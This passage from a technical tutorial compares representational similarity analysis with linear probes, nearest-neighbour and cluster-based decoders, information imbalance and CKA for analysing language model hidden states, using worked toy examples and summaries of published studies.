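The first two layers encode slope identically, and the probe does equally well on both. Their RSA scores differ because length contributes more to the distances between representations in the first. RSA therefore measures how prominent slope is in those distances, and a readout may still be able to recover slope when the score is low.

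The score rises with slope's share of the squared distance but doesn't equal it. Shares of 10%, 50% and 90% correspond to noise-free scores of 0.11, 0.71 and 0.99.

The distances contain more information than the score. Schütt and colleagues point out that, if noise is equally strong in every direction, a full distance matrix captures what any linear readout could extract, whereas a single linear decoder shows the hidden states along only one direction. In the first layer of the table, the distances fix the positions of the four clusters up to rotation, reflection and shift, and those positions show that a straight line separates steep from shallow. RSA loses this information when it reduces the matrix to its correlation with one hypothesis.

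### Separating competing variables

A researcher who knows that length also affects the hidden states can write a second hypothesis matrix for it and regress the distances on both:

d_ij = β_0 + β_S S_ij + β_L L_ij + error.

In the noise-free layer with a = 3 and b = 1, this recovers β_S = 4b² = 4 and β_L = 4a² = 36 exactly. Noise with standard deviation s raises the average squared distance by 2s² per unit. This increase is the same for every kind of pair, so on average it raises β_0 and doesn't change the other two coefficients. The coefficients also give slope's share of the distance between clusters, 4/(4 + 36), the same tenth found earlier.

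Regression is even more useful when length and slope are correlated. Suppose again that 90% of steep prompts are long and 90% of shallow ones are short. The two labels then correlate at 0.8, and their hypothesis matrices correlate at 0.8² = 0.64. The ordinary RSA score for slope rises from 0.11 to 0.70, although slope is encoded no more strongly than before. A layer that encodes length alone, with b = 0, would still score 0.64 for slope. Regression recovers the correct slope coefficients in both cases, 4 and 0.

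Many researchers report a partial correlation instead. It removes what length predicts from both the distances and the slope hypothesis, then correlates what remains. In the noise-free examples, the partial correlation is 1 whenever b is above zero, because only slope remains. With noise, it is 0.30, 0.55 and 0.94 for the three layers in the table. A partial correlation therefore measures how well slope explains the distances that length leaves unexplained. It can be high for a variable that contributes very little to the total, so a high value isn't evidence of prominence.

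The exact result depends on squaring the distances. Two prompts that differ in both slope and length have a squared distance of 40, the sum of 4 and 36, but their ordinary distance is about 6.3, less than the sum of 2 and 6. Regression also can't correct for a nuisance variable the researcher hasn't thought of. If that variable is correlated with slope, the slope coefficient will include part of its effect. The usual standard errors for the coefficients are also too small, because they are calculated as if the pairs were independent.

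### Hypotheses about structure

A probe needs a target to output, such as a class or a number. RSA only needs a measure of how similar two prompts should be, so it can test hypotheses about objects that are hard to express as labels. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, used RSA to test whether networks encode the grammatical structure of sentences, which linguists draw as trees. A probe trained to output whole trees would have to be complicated, and it might compute much of the structure itself rather than read it from the network's representations.

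Their measure of similarity, called a tree kernel, counts the fragments that two trees share. The tree for "the apple" has a top node with two branches, one for the article and one for the noun. It contains six fragments, which are the article with its word, the noun with its word, and the top node with both words, either word or neither. "The pear" shares three of them. To keep large trees from seeming similar to everything, Chrupała and Alishahi divide the count K by the geometric mean of each tree's count with itself:

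K′(t₁, t₂) = K(t₁, t₂) / √( K(t₁, t₁) K(t₂, t₂) ).

For "the apple" and "the pear" this is 3/6 = 0.5. For "the apple" and "an orange" it is 1/6, because they share only the fragment without words. A setting λ controls how much large fragments count. At λ = 1 they count in full. At λ = 0.5 they count for less, so partly matching trees are more similar.

They first tested the method on small recurrent networks that read arithmetic expressions such as ((6+2)−(3+7)). One network was trained to compute the expression's value, keeping only the last digit of each intermediate result. Another was trained to predict the depth of the expression's syntax tree, and a third to rewrite the expression with each operator before its operands. All the scores below are correlations, and those for the probes compare predicted with true values on held-out data.

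| Training | Probe, value | Probe, depth | RSA, value | RSA, depth | RSA, tree similarity (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.23 | −0.33 |
| Compute value | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Predict depth | −0.03 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.72 | −0.06 |
| Rewrite | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

The network that computes values resembles the two-unit layer with a = 3. A probe predicts depth from its hidden states with a correlation of 0.70, but depth has almost no effect on the distances between those states (RSA score 0.05). The probe does even better on the untrained network, so the correlation isn't evidence that the network learned anything about depth.

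The untrained network's score of −0.33 for tree similarity is harder to interpret. Chrupała and Alishahi attribute it to the trees mostly being far apart while the network's hidden states are mostly close together. That can't be the full explanation, because a correlation doesn't depend on the average level of either variable. They suggest subtracting the untrained score from the trained one to estimate the effect of learning. This gives 0.86 for the rewriting network, but it is hard to say what the difference means without knowing what caused the negative score.

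They also propose a hybrid method that, unlike ordinary RSA, trains weights. It measures each expression's similarity to 200 reference expressions, once using hidden states and once using trees, and fits a regression that predicts the tree similarities from the hidden-state similarities. For tree similarity at λ = 0.5, the network that computes values scored 0.61 with the hybrid method and 0.01 with ordinary RSA. The hybrid score is also weak evidence of learning, since the untrained network reached 0.63.

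For English, they used 2,002 sentences from blogs, emails, reviews and similar sources, and replaced every word in the trees with the same placeholder so that shared vocabulary would not count as shared structure. They tested the 24-layer version of BERT. At λ = 0.5, its best layer scored 0.32, compared with 0.14 for the best layer of an untrained copy. But a count of the words in each sentence scored 0.18, so part of the correlation doesn't require knowledge of grammar. At λ = 1, BERT still scored 0.18, while the word counts fell to −0.01 and the untrained copy to −0.07, so the evidence that BERT had learned grammatical structure is stronger under this stricter measure. Scores peaked between layers 15 and 22, depending on the measure, and then declined.

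### Comparing hidden states with word associations

The reference matrix can also come from the model's own behaviour. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) asked how closely the similarities between words in a model's hidden states match the associations it produces in psychological experiments. They tested eight openly available models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, most of them from 2024, on 5,000 common English nouns.

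In the forced-choice experiment, each prompt gave a cue word and 16 candidates, and the model had to pick the two most closely related to the cue. For each cue, the researchers divided the other 4,999 nouns into 313 groups of candidates. In the free-association experiment, the model listed any five words associated with the cue, and the researchers repeated this 126 times per cue. The two experiments took over 17.5 million trials. Two cues counted as similar if the model gave similar responses to them, after an adjustment that reduced the influence of words that were common responses regardless of the cue.

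For the hidden states, they took each noun's vector at every layer and subtracted the average vector of all the nouns. Without this step, the vectors all point in roughly the same direction, so their cosine similarities are all high. They then correlated the two sets of similarities over 500,000 pairs of words.

Averaged over models, layers and prompts, the correlation with the hidden states was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. FastText, an older set of word vectors, scored 0.20 and BERT scored 0.11. The highest score, 0.74, came from averaging the hidden-state similarities of the other seven models. Schiekiera and colleagues say that forced choice recovers about 58% of this cross-model alignment, which is 0.43 divided by 0.74. The ratio of the squared correlations, which measure explained variance, is about a third.

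The gap between the forced-choice and free-association experiments shows that a low RSA score can come from a poor reference matrix. Both sets of responses came from the same models, but in free association a model could answer with any word, so two related cues often had few responses in common. The forced-choice data did not need compression, but compressing the free-association data into fewer dimensions raised their correlation with the hidden states, which suggests that noise had masked some of the agreement.

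Much of the agreement could reflect facts about English that all language models learn. To check this, Schiekiera and colleagues used the regression approach to predict hidden-state similarity from FastText, BERT and the other models, and then added the two behavioural matrices. They tested the predictions on pairs in which both words were new, because a pair that shares a word with the training set is not independent of it. Adding behaviour raised the average R² from 0.569 to 0.587, and almost all of the gain came from forced choice. Behaviour therefore contains some information specific to each model, but little beyond what the other models already provide. The gain also depends on how the similarities are computed. Forced choice added 0.022 when the average vector was subtracted, but only 0.004 when it was not.

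Schiekiera and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational and suggest altering hidden states to see whether the associations change as predicted.

The layer with the best match depended heavily on the text around the word. When the prompt asked for the word's meaning or contained the instructions for one of the experiments, the match with forced choice peaked about 30% of the way through the network on average (roughly layer 10 in a 32-layer model). When the researchers averaged each word's hidden states over 50 ordinary sentences, it peaked about 72% of the way through (roughly layer 23). The researchers suggest that averaging over sentences mixes different senses and topics, which would weaken the match in earlier layers.

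## Decoding from nearest neighbours, class averages and clusters

An RSA score describes a whole layer with one number, so it doesn't show which slope the model encoded for a particular prompt or which slopes are hard to tell apart. Several methods predict a label for each new prompt from similarities, without fitting readout weights. Their accuracy can be compared with a known chance level, and a researcher can inspect the individual errors.

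### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour decoder stores the hidden states and labels of the training prompts. For a new prompt, it computes the distance to every stored hidden state, picks the k closest, and outputs their most common label, or the average of their labels if the task variable is a number.

Long distances don't affect the result of nearest-neighbour decoding. In the two-unit layer with a = 3 and b = 1, slope had an RSA score of only 0.11 because prompt length dominated the distances. But if the clusters are tight, the decoder gets every slope right, because a prompt's nearest neighbours all come from its own cluster. This requires stored prompts from every cluster. If the training set had no short prompts about steep lines, the nearest neighbours of such a prompt would be short prompts about shallow lines, and the decoder would get its slope wrong.

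Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, applied the method to BERT and its close relative RoBERTa. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each training example, the researchers stored one hidden state from the last layer, subtracted each unit's mean and divided by its standard deviation. Closer neighbours counted for more. A neighbour at squared distance d_i had the weight

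w_i = exp(−d_i/T) / Σ_(j in K) exp(−d_j/T),

where K is the set of the k nearest neighbours, and the score of a label was the total weight of the neighbours with that label. The temperature T controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. Rajani and colleagues chose k and T using labelled validation data, so the method had settings to tune even though it had no readout weights.

The neighbours can help explain an error. BERT wrongly classified a sentence pair about a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt as a contradiction. Its four nearest training examples were all contradictions that mentioned colours. This suggested that BERT had learned to associate colours with contradiction, and a separate method for finding influential words supported this. In another test, Rajani and colleagues removed the 10% of training examples that the decoder retrieved most often and retrained BERT.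 Performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% after removing the same number at random. An RSA correlation could not have shown that the retrieved examples mattered to what BERT learned, as this test did.

A nearest-neighbour probe is not always the best way to find information. *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly* (2025) compared one with a linear probe on reasoning tasks with varying amounts of redundant information. The nearest-neighbour probe could distinguish between the tasks, but its scores stayed relatively low. The gap between the two probes narrowed on the harder tasks.

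### Nearest class average

Another decoder stores the average c_g of the training hidden states for each label g. It gives a new hidden state h the label g that minimises ‖h − c_g‖². Haxby and colleagues compared chair and shoe patterns in a similar way, using correlation instead of distance.

Averaging can remove a nuisance variable. In the layer with a = 3 and b = 1, half the steep prompts are long and half are short, so their average is (0, 1), while the average for shallow prompts is (0, −1). The two averages differ only in slope. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the decoder is 97.7% accurate, the same as the best linear probe.

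This depends on a balanced set of prompts. If 90% of steep prompts are long and 90% of shallow ones are short, the averages move to (2.4, 1) and (−2.4, −1), and the decoder mostly measures length. It is right on almost all prompts where length and slope agree and wrong on almost all the rest, for an accuracy of 90%. With the same imbalance, the trained probe reached 98.2% overall and 83% on the prompts where length and slope disagreed, because fitting the weights partly corrects for the correlation between the two variables.

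### Matching whole patterns of similarity

Both of these decoders need labelled hidden states from the same layer of the same model. In *What Makes Different People's Representations Alike*, Raizada and Connolly (2012) found a way to transfer labels between systems with different units. They used Haxby and colleagues' brain scans of six people viewing eight categories of picture. For each person, they correlated the brain patterns for every pair of categories, which gave 28 numbers.

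They then treated one person's categories as unlabelled. For each of the 40,320 possible labellings of the eight categories, they rearranged the rows and columns of that person's similarity matrix and correlated it with the average matrix of the other five people. The labelling with the highest correlation was the prediction. This is the same calculation as an RSA score, but the output is the best labelling instead of the score.

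This method got 44 of 48 categories right (91.7%), where chance is 12.5%. For five of the six people, it labelled every category correctly. In a harder test, Raizada and Connolly chose the most informative brain locations for each person separately. The sets ranged from 473 to 1,346 locations, and no location was in all six, but accuracy was still 87.5%. The same procedure could be run on two language models with hidden states of different sizes.

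Matching similarities to a reference matrix can't decode two categories, such as steep and shallow lines, because the similarity of A to B equals the similarity of B to A, so swapping the labels changes nothing. It also fails for larger sets in which every pair is equally similar, which rules out any reference matrix that only records whether two slopes are the same. A reference matrix of slope differences wouldn't fully solve the problem, because reversing the order of eight evenly spaced slopes gives exactly the same matrix.

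Having some labelled items removes this ambiguity. Anderson, Zinszer and Raizada (2016), in *Representational similarity encoding for fMRI*, used scans of nine people thinking about 60 nouns, and described each noun by how often it occurred near other words in large collections of text. They held out two nouns at a time and decoded them in three steps:

1. Correlate each of the two unlabelled brain patterns with the 58 labelled ones, which gives each pattern a list of 58 similarities.
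2. Correlate the word vectors of the two held-out nouns with those of the same 58 nouns, which gives two more lists.
3. Choose the pairing of patterns with nouns for which the lists correlate best.

Over all 1,770 pairs of nouns, the method averaged 78% accuracy with word vectors based on 25 verbs and 84% with vectors of 500 numbers, where guessing would give 50%. Averaging the similarities over the nine people before decoding raised these figures to 86% and 93%. The decoder used no labelled brain patterns for either noun in a pair, so it can label items that a nearest-neighbour decoder could not. However, it needs a description of each candidate from another source, here the word vectors.

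Anderson and colleagues also predicted the brain pattern for a new noun, as an average of the labelled patterns weighted by similarity in meaning:

b_new = (1/C) Σ_i corr(s_new, s_i) b_i.

Here s is a noun's word vector, b is its brain pattern and C is the sum of the absolute correlations. Anderson and colleagues emphasise that the similarity method has "zero tunable parameters", while a regression from 25 features to 500 brain locations has 12,500 weights. With the 25 features, the two methods were about equally accurate, at 76% and 77%. With 500 features, the regression overfitted and the similarity method did better. But the regression had no penalty on large weights. Anderson and colleagues cite a study that reached 85% on the same data with 10,000 features and a penalised regression, slightly above their own best result for individual people.

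### A label that combines two units

Which of these methods works best depends on how a layer encodes the label. For example, in the two-unit layer with a = b = 1 and many prompts in each cluster, the label could be the product of the two units' signs. Predicting this label, which is the same-sign label from earlier, is known as the exclusive-or problem.

If the clusters are tight, a prompt's nearest neighbours come from its own cluster and share its label, so nearest-neighbour decoding is almost perfect. A linear readout can classify at most three of the four clusters correctly. Decoding by nearest class average is no better than guessing, because both class averages are at (0, 0).

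RSA on squared distances gives a score of zero. Pairs of prompts with the same label are either in the same cluster, at a squared distance of 0, or in opposite corners, at a squared distance of 8, so their average is 4. Pairs with different labels differ in exactly one unit, so their squared distance is always 4. Because the two averages are equal, the squared distances don't correlate with the hypothesis. Cosine similarity also gives zero. Unsquared distances give 0.28, but only because taking the square root shrinks the longest distances most.

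### A thousand noisy units

In the opposite case, the label is simple but hard to see among other variation. If a = 0 and b = 1, and we add 1,000 units that contain only noise, the layer has 1,002 units, each with noise of standard deviation 0.5, and only one encodes slope.

The noise in each unit adds an average of 0.5 to the squared distance between two prompts, with a variance of 0.5. Over 1,002 units, the noise adds an average of 501, with a standard deviation of about 22. A difference in slope adds only 4. A new prompt is therefore closer to a prompt with the same slope than to one with the opposite slope only about 56% of the time.

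The covariance between the squared distances and the slope hypothesis is 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the RSA score is about 1/(0.5 × 22.6) = 0.09. A linear readout that ignores the noisy units is still 97.7% accurate.

The table compares the methods on both layers, with noise of 0.5 per unit. The second-layer figures for neighbours and class averages assume 256 labelled prompts, half of them steep, and use a normal approximation.

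| Method | Product of signs | 1,000 added noise units |
|---|---|---|
| Single nearest neighbour | 93% | 64% |
| Vote among the 51 nearest | close to 96% | 84% |
| Nearest class average | 50% | 92% |
| Best linear readout | 70% | 97.7% |
| RSA score | 0 | 0.09 |

In the second layer, methods that combine more prompts do better because independent noise averages out. With 1,000 prompts per slope instead of 128, nearest class average would reach 97%. RSA also combines information from 32,640 pairs, so shuffling the slopes would produce scores with a standard deviation of only about 0.004, and RSA's low score would still be clearly significant.

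### DirectProbe

Zhou and Srikumar (2021) wanted to evaluate hidden states without committing to one kind of classifier. In one of their tasks, the same classifier's accuracy varied by up to 8% between training runs. Their method, *DirectProbe*, divides the labelled hidden states into clusters. Each hidden state starts as its own cluster. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters with the same label, unless the merged cluster's convex hull (the smallest convex region that contains its points) would overlap with that of a cluster with a different label. It stops when no more merges are possible.

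If there are as many clusters as labels, a flat boundary can separate any two labels. More clusters than labels suggests that at least one boundary has to be curved or bent. If its clusters are tight, the exclusive-or layer would give three clusters for two labels. The algorithm can merge one pair of opposite corners into a band through the middle, but this band prevents the other pair from merging.

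On a task with 17 parts of speech, Zhou and Srikumar used DirectProbe and found 17 clusters each for ELMo, two versions of BERT and the smaller version of RoBERTa, but 1,487 for the larger RoBERTa. A linear classifier still fitted 99.97% of the larger model's training examples, so the number of clusters can be very high even when a linear readout makes hardly any errors. On small datasets, the number can be misleadingly low, because with far fewer prompts than units, DirectProbe would find one cluster per label even for random labels.

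Zhou and Srikumar also measured the smallest distance between clusters with different labels. Across the layers of BERT, this distance rose and then fell, as did the accuracy of the best classifier. They divided the range of distances between labels into three equal parts and found that between 93% and 99.97% of classification errors, depending on the task, involved label pairs in the lowest part. This is weaker evidence for tasks where most pairs were in that part, such as grammatical dependencies (928 of 1,081 pairs). Training BERT further on a task (fine-tuning) moved the clusters apart. For relations between nouns, the smallest distance grew from 0.42 to 4.73 while accuracy rose from 86.9% to 90.0%. A larger distance does not by itself show that labels are easier to read, because doubling every hidden state would also double the distance.

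DirectProbe can also predict labels by assigning a new point to the nearest cluster. This was more accurate than using a single nearest neighbour in every comparison, and on some tasks it came close to the best trained classifier. The method fits many linear boundaries to labelled data, although it doesn't use any one of them as the final readout. It searches for weights that separate two clusters to check whether they overlap, and it trains a linear support vector machine to measure the distance between them. Zhou and Srikumar's description of the method as working without training classifiers is therefore only partly right.

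### Neighbourhoods and density peaks across layers

Neighbours can also be used to compare two layers without predicting anything. Neighbourhood overlap is the average share of a point's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both layers. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) also defines a version with labels, which measures how many of a point's neighbours share its label. The choice of k sets the scale of the comparison. That study used k = 30, a tenth of the number of images in each class, and found similar results over a wide range of k.

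Schiekiera and colleagues used neighbourhood overlap alongside RSA to compare a model's word associations with its hidden states. By both measures, associations from forced choice matched the hidden states better than those from free association did, so the result doesn't depend on the long distances that influence RSA.

Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, looked for clusters in the last-token hidden states of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on 9,181 multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects. Their algorithm estimates how many dimensions the data effectively occupy, then estimates the density around each point using the distance to its 16th nearest neighbour. Each peak in density becomes a cluster, and the algorithm merges peaks when the dip between them could be due to chance. The clustering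 doesn't use labels. The researchers compared the clusters with the subjects afterwards, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, the match between clusters and subjects was below 0.27 when the prompt contained only the question, and rose to 0.82 when it also contained five worked examples. The best match came in the first few layers, where 75 of 77 clusters drew more than 80% of their points from a single subject. Part of this rise may come from text shared between prompts. The examples came from a set with only five per subject, so if each prompt used examples from its own subject, all prompts about that subject would have most of their text in common.

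In later layers, Doimo and colleagues compared the clusters with the answer letters, A to D. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the match was about 0.25 after fine-tuning but below 0.05 with worked examples, although accuracy on the questions was similar. A model can therefore answer about as well with almost no visible clusters for the answers. The researchers explain that hidden states can be on the correct side of a linear boundary but so close to it that there is no gap between the groups. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference was much smaller, with a match of about 0.45 after fine-tuning and 0.35 to 0.40 with worked examples.

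Neighbourhood overlap showed where fine-tuning had changed the models. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 and in Mistral, the overlap between the original and fine-tuned versions fell from 0.5 to roughly 0.3 between layers 13 and 17. The density estimates are reliable up to about 15 to 20 effective dimensions, a limit that matters for noisy layers. The hidden states in this study had between 4 and 22 effective dimensions.

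### Information imbalance

Neighbourhood overlap is symmetric, so it can't show that one layer predicts another better than the reverse. *Ranking the information content of distance measures* (2021) introduced information imbalance for this purpose. For each point i, take its nearest neighbour in space X, then count how that neighbour ranks among i's neighbours in space Y. With N points, the imbalance is

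Δ(X → Y) = (2/(N − 1)) × (average rank in Y of the nearest neighbour in X).

Δ(X → Y) is close to 0 if near neighbours in X are also near neighbours in Y, and about 1 if X has no relation to Y. Suppose X is a number x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and Y is x². Nearby values of x have nearby squares, so Δ(X → Y) is close to 0. But the point with the nearest square is as likely to have the opposite sign as the same sign, so Δ(Y → X) is 2/3.

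Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, applied it to DeepSeek-V3, an openly available 671-billion-parameter model. They ran between 1,000 and 3,000 sentences from novels through the model in English and in another language, and measured how well the neighbours of an English sentence predicted the neighbours of its translation. Prediction was best in the central layers for all six language pairs. English tended to predict the other languages better than they predicted English. On English text alone, DeepSeek-V3's hidden states predicted those of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 better than Llama-3's predicted DeepSeek-V3's.

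The researchers also compared ways of reducing a sentence to one vector. Averaging over many tokens gave lower imbalance than using the last token alone, and in deep layers, averaging over more tokens kept lowering it. They conclude that meaning is spread across many tokens, so a study that uses only the last token could miss some of it. When they shuffled the pairs of translations, the imbalance rose to 1 in every layer, which confirms that the match depends on the correct pairing. Meaning may not account for the whole match, though, because translations also tend to share names and have similar lengths.

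Information imbalance uses only one neighbour per point, so noise affects it strongly. With 256 prompts and the layer with 1,000 added noise units, the imbalance from the whole layer to its slope unit would be roughly 0.85, close to the value for unrelated data, even though the layer contains an exact copy of the unit.

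## How similarity scores and linear readouts are related mathematically

RSA and a linear probe can give very different scores for the same layer, even though their formulas are closely related. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) proved in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that several popular ways of comparing two networks measure how well their linear readouts agree, averaged over many possible targets. Replacing the second network with a single label gives the RSA score in the two-unit layer. Changing one matrix in the formula then gives a measure of how well a linear regression predicts the label.

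### A readout with an adjustable penalty

Let X contain the hidden states for M prompts, with the average of each column subtracted, and let z contain a target value for each prompt. Harvey and colleagues choose the readout weights w that maximise

(1/M) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀG(X)w.

The first term is large when the readout Xw rises and falls with the target. Doubling the weights would always double this term, so the second term charges for large weights. The matrix G(X) sets the price of each direction. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1/M)Xᵀz = G(X)w, and therefore

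w* = (1/M) G(X)⁻¹Xᵀz.

With G(X) = C_X + λI, where C_X = XᵀX/M is the covariance matrix of the units, this is ridge regression. Multiplying X by the weights gives the readout's value for every prompt:

Xw* = K_X z, where K_X = (1/M) X G(X)⁻¹Xᵀ.

The matrix K_X has one row and one column per prompt, and each entry measures the similarity between two prompts' hidden states. The readout for a prompt is therefore a sum of all the prompts' target values, each weighted by its prompt's similarity to the one being read out. A researcher could compute the same readout from the weights on units or, without knowing those weights, from similarities to labelled prompts.

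### Averaging over targets

Now take a second system, such as another layer or another model, with hidden states Y for the same prompts. Its readout for the same target is K_Y z. The two readouts agree to the extent that their inner product is large:

⟨Xw*, Yv*⟩ = zᵀK_X K_Y z = Σ_ij (K_X K_Y)_ij z_i z_j.

Suppose the targets are random, with each prompt's value drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of z_i z_j is then 1 when i and j are the same prompt and 0 otherwise, so only the diagonal entries remain:

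average agreement = Tr(K_X K_Y) = Σ_ij (K_X)_ij (K_Y)_ij.

The sum on the right multiplies matching entries of two similarity matrices and adds the products, which is the main step in correlating the matrices. Comparing two similarity matrices is therefore the same as training linear readouts for every possible target on both systems and averaging how closely the readouts agree.

Dividing by the sizes of the two matrices, ‖K_X‖ and ‖K_Y‖, gives a score between 0 and 1. A matrix's size here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The average squared difference between the readouts, which measures their disagreement, is ‖K_X − K_Y‖². The choice of penalty determines which known measure results.

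| Penalty G(X) | Price of a weight | Resulting measure |
|---|---|---|
| A multiple of I | The same in every direction | Score: linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) |
| C_X | Proportional to the direction's variance | Score: average squared canonical correlation |
| C_X + λI | A mixture of the two | Average squared difference: squared GULP distance |

Canonical correlation analysis finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The result in the table assumes both systems have the same number of units. GULP, a more recent distance from Boix-Adsera and colleagues, compares predictions from ridge regression. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) put canonical correlation and CKA in separate categories because canonical correlation learns an explicit mapping between units.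 The newer result shows that they are the same calculation with different penalties. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) used the penalty (1 − α)C_X + αI, which gives canonical correlation at α = 0 and changes gradually to CKA at α = 1.

### CKA and RSA

CKA uses inner products between hidden states, while RSA often uses distances. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that the two are largely equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. For squared Euclidean distances, the reason is short. If the hidden states have an average of zero, then

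d_ij = ‖h_i‖² + ‖h_j‖² − 2h_i·h_j.

Subtracting the averages of row i and column j, then adding back the overall average, cancels the first two terms and leaves −2h_i·h_j. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) extends the equivalence to nonlinear versions of both methods.

Without noise, centring makes no difference in the two-unit layer, because all the hidden states are equally far from the average. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a = b = 1, ordinary RSA gives 0.49 and CKA gives 0.57. A prompt with unusually large noise is far from all the others, and centring removes most of this effect.

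The standard formula for CKA also includes the diagonal of the similarity matrix, which can inflate the score when a layer has many units and few prompts. With 256 prompts, slope would get a CKA score of about 0.11 in the layer with 1,000 added noise units, but a random label would get about 0.06. RSA leaves out the diagonal, so a random label scores about zero on average.

### One label instead of a second system

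To score a layer for a single task variable, replace Y with the column of labels z. Its similarity matrix is proportional to zzᵀ whatever the penalty, so the score becomes

zᵀK_X z / (‖K_X‖ ‖z‖²).

If G is the identity matrix, the weights are w* = (1/M)Xᵀz. With equal numbers of steep prompts (+1) and shallow prompts (−1), w* is half the difference between the two class averages, which is (0, b) in the two-unit layer. Like the trained probe, this readout puts all its weight on the slope unit, so it classifies prompts just as accurately.

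The same readout produces a low similarity score because of the denominator. Its agreement with the label, zᵀK_X z/‖z‖², is b², which doesn't depend on length. But ‖K_X‖² is the average squared size of the layer's readouts for random targets, and a strong length signal makes those readouts larger. Here ‖K_X‖ = √(a⁴ + b⁴), so the score is

b² / √(a⁴ + b⁴),

the value that RSA gave. Raising a from 1 to 3 leaves the numerator at 1 and increases the denominator from 1.41 to 9.06, which lowers the score from 0.71 to 0.11. A probe's accuracy has no such denominator, because multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change which prompts it classifies as steep.

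Setting G = C_X has the same effect as whitening the hidden states first. Both units then have a variance of 1, whatever a and b were, and the score is 1/√2 = 0.71 in all three layers. A ridge penalty gives each layer a score between its unwhitened score and 0.71.

| a (length) | b (slope) | G = I | G = C_X + I | G = C_X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
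| 1 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

The same pattern holds in any layer. Principal component analysis splits a layer into uncorrelated directions. Let v_k be the variance of direction k, and let c_k be the correlation between the label and the hidden states' positions along that direction. The score is then

Σ_k g_k c_k² / √(Σ_k g_k²),

where g_k = v_k for CKA, g_k = v_k/(v_k + λ) for the ridge penalty and g_k = 1 after whitening. CKA therefore gives most weight to the directions in which the hidden states vary most. After whitening, every direction counts equally, and the sum of the c_k² is the R² of an unpenalised linear regression. With N directions, the whitened score is simply

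R² / √N.

With whitening, the score therefore measures linear accessibility instead of prominence. With noise of 0.5, the three whitened scores are 0.57, 0.57 and 0.69. The first two are equal because R² is 0.8 in both layers, as it was for the probe. Whitening also corrects for overlap between units. When length and slope are correlated, as in the earlier example, the ordinary score rises sharply in the noise-free layer with a = 3, but the whitened score stays at 0.71. Whitening can't correct for a missing slope signal, so a layer that encodes only length would still score 0.64 for slope, as it does with ordinary RSA.

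Dividing by √N makes whitened scores hard to compare between layers with different numbers of units. An R² of 0.8 gives a score of 0.57 in a layer with two units, but 0.025 in a layer with 1,002 units.

Whitening also overfits in the same way as an unpenalised probe. With 256 prompts and several thousand units, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so a researcher would have to use the pseudo-inverse instead. If the prompts are in general position, whitening then makes every pair of prompts equally similar, and all balanced labels, even random ones, get a score of 1/√255, or about 0.06. Even with enough prompts, some directions may have very little variance. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that canonical correlation is sensitive to small disturbances when the variances differ greatly, since whitening magnifies the directions with the least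 variance most. A ridge penalty reduces both problems, but the researcher then has to choose its strength.

### Average agreement and agreement on one task

The theorem concerns two systems and an average over many targets, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the systems agree on a particular task. Suppose one layer encodes both length and slope, with a = 3 and b = 1, and another encodes only length, with a = 3. The CKA between them is

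a² / √(a⁴ + b⁴) = 0.994.

The second layer contains no information about slope. Its readout for slope is zero for every prompt, and so is the agreement between the two readouts. The missing variable barely lowers CKA because slope contributed little to the first layer's similarity matrix. Whitening both layers lowers the score to 0.71, but the score still doesn't show which variable is missing.

Harvey and colleagues give formulas for the highest and lowest possible agreement as well as the average. For targets of a fixed size, these extremes are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X). In the example, agreement is highest when the target is length. They suggest that a researcher with a hypothesis about a specific target z calculate zᵀK_X K_Y z directly, which would have shown the difference in slope.

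The theorem also assumes that the target values of different prompts are uncorrelated. Under this assumption, two prompts that differ by one comma are as likely to have opposite target values as similar values. Few real tasks satisfy it, since small changes in wording usually leave the slope unchanged. If the targets have a covariance matrix K_z, the average agreement becomes Tr(K_X K_z K_Y). Setting K_z = I gives the original theorem, and setting K_z = zzᵀ gives agreement on one task. In an appendix, Harvey and colleagues sketch a version in which targets vary smoothly with the input, but they leave a full study of it to later work. They also leave classifiers such as logistic regression to later work, because the proof uses the exact formula for the regression weights.

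They also prove that, once the hidden states are rescaled to suit the penalty, a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between the two systems' readouts. The Procrustes distance is the distance that remains after rotating and reflecting one set of hidden states to match the other as closely as possible. The reverse is reliable only if the similarity matrices K_X and K_Y differ in few dimensions. If each matrix has diagonal entries that sum to 1, the Procrustes distance can be as large as 1.41. But if the difference between the matrices is spread evenly over 50 dimensions, ‖K_X − K_Y‖ can't exceed 0.28, even for representations with very different shapes. Procrustes distance is therefore a stricter test than agreement between readouts.

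### Similarity relative to a set of allowed maps

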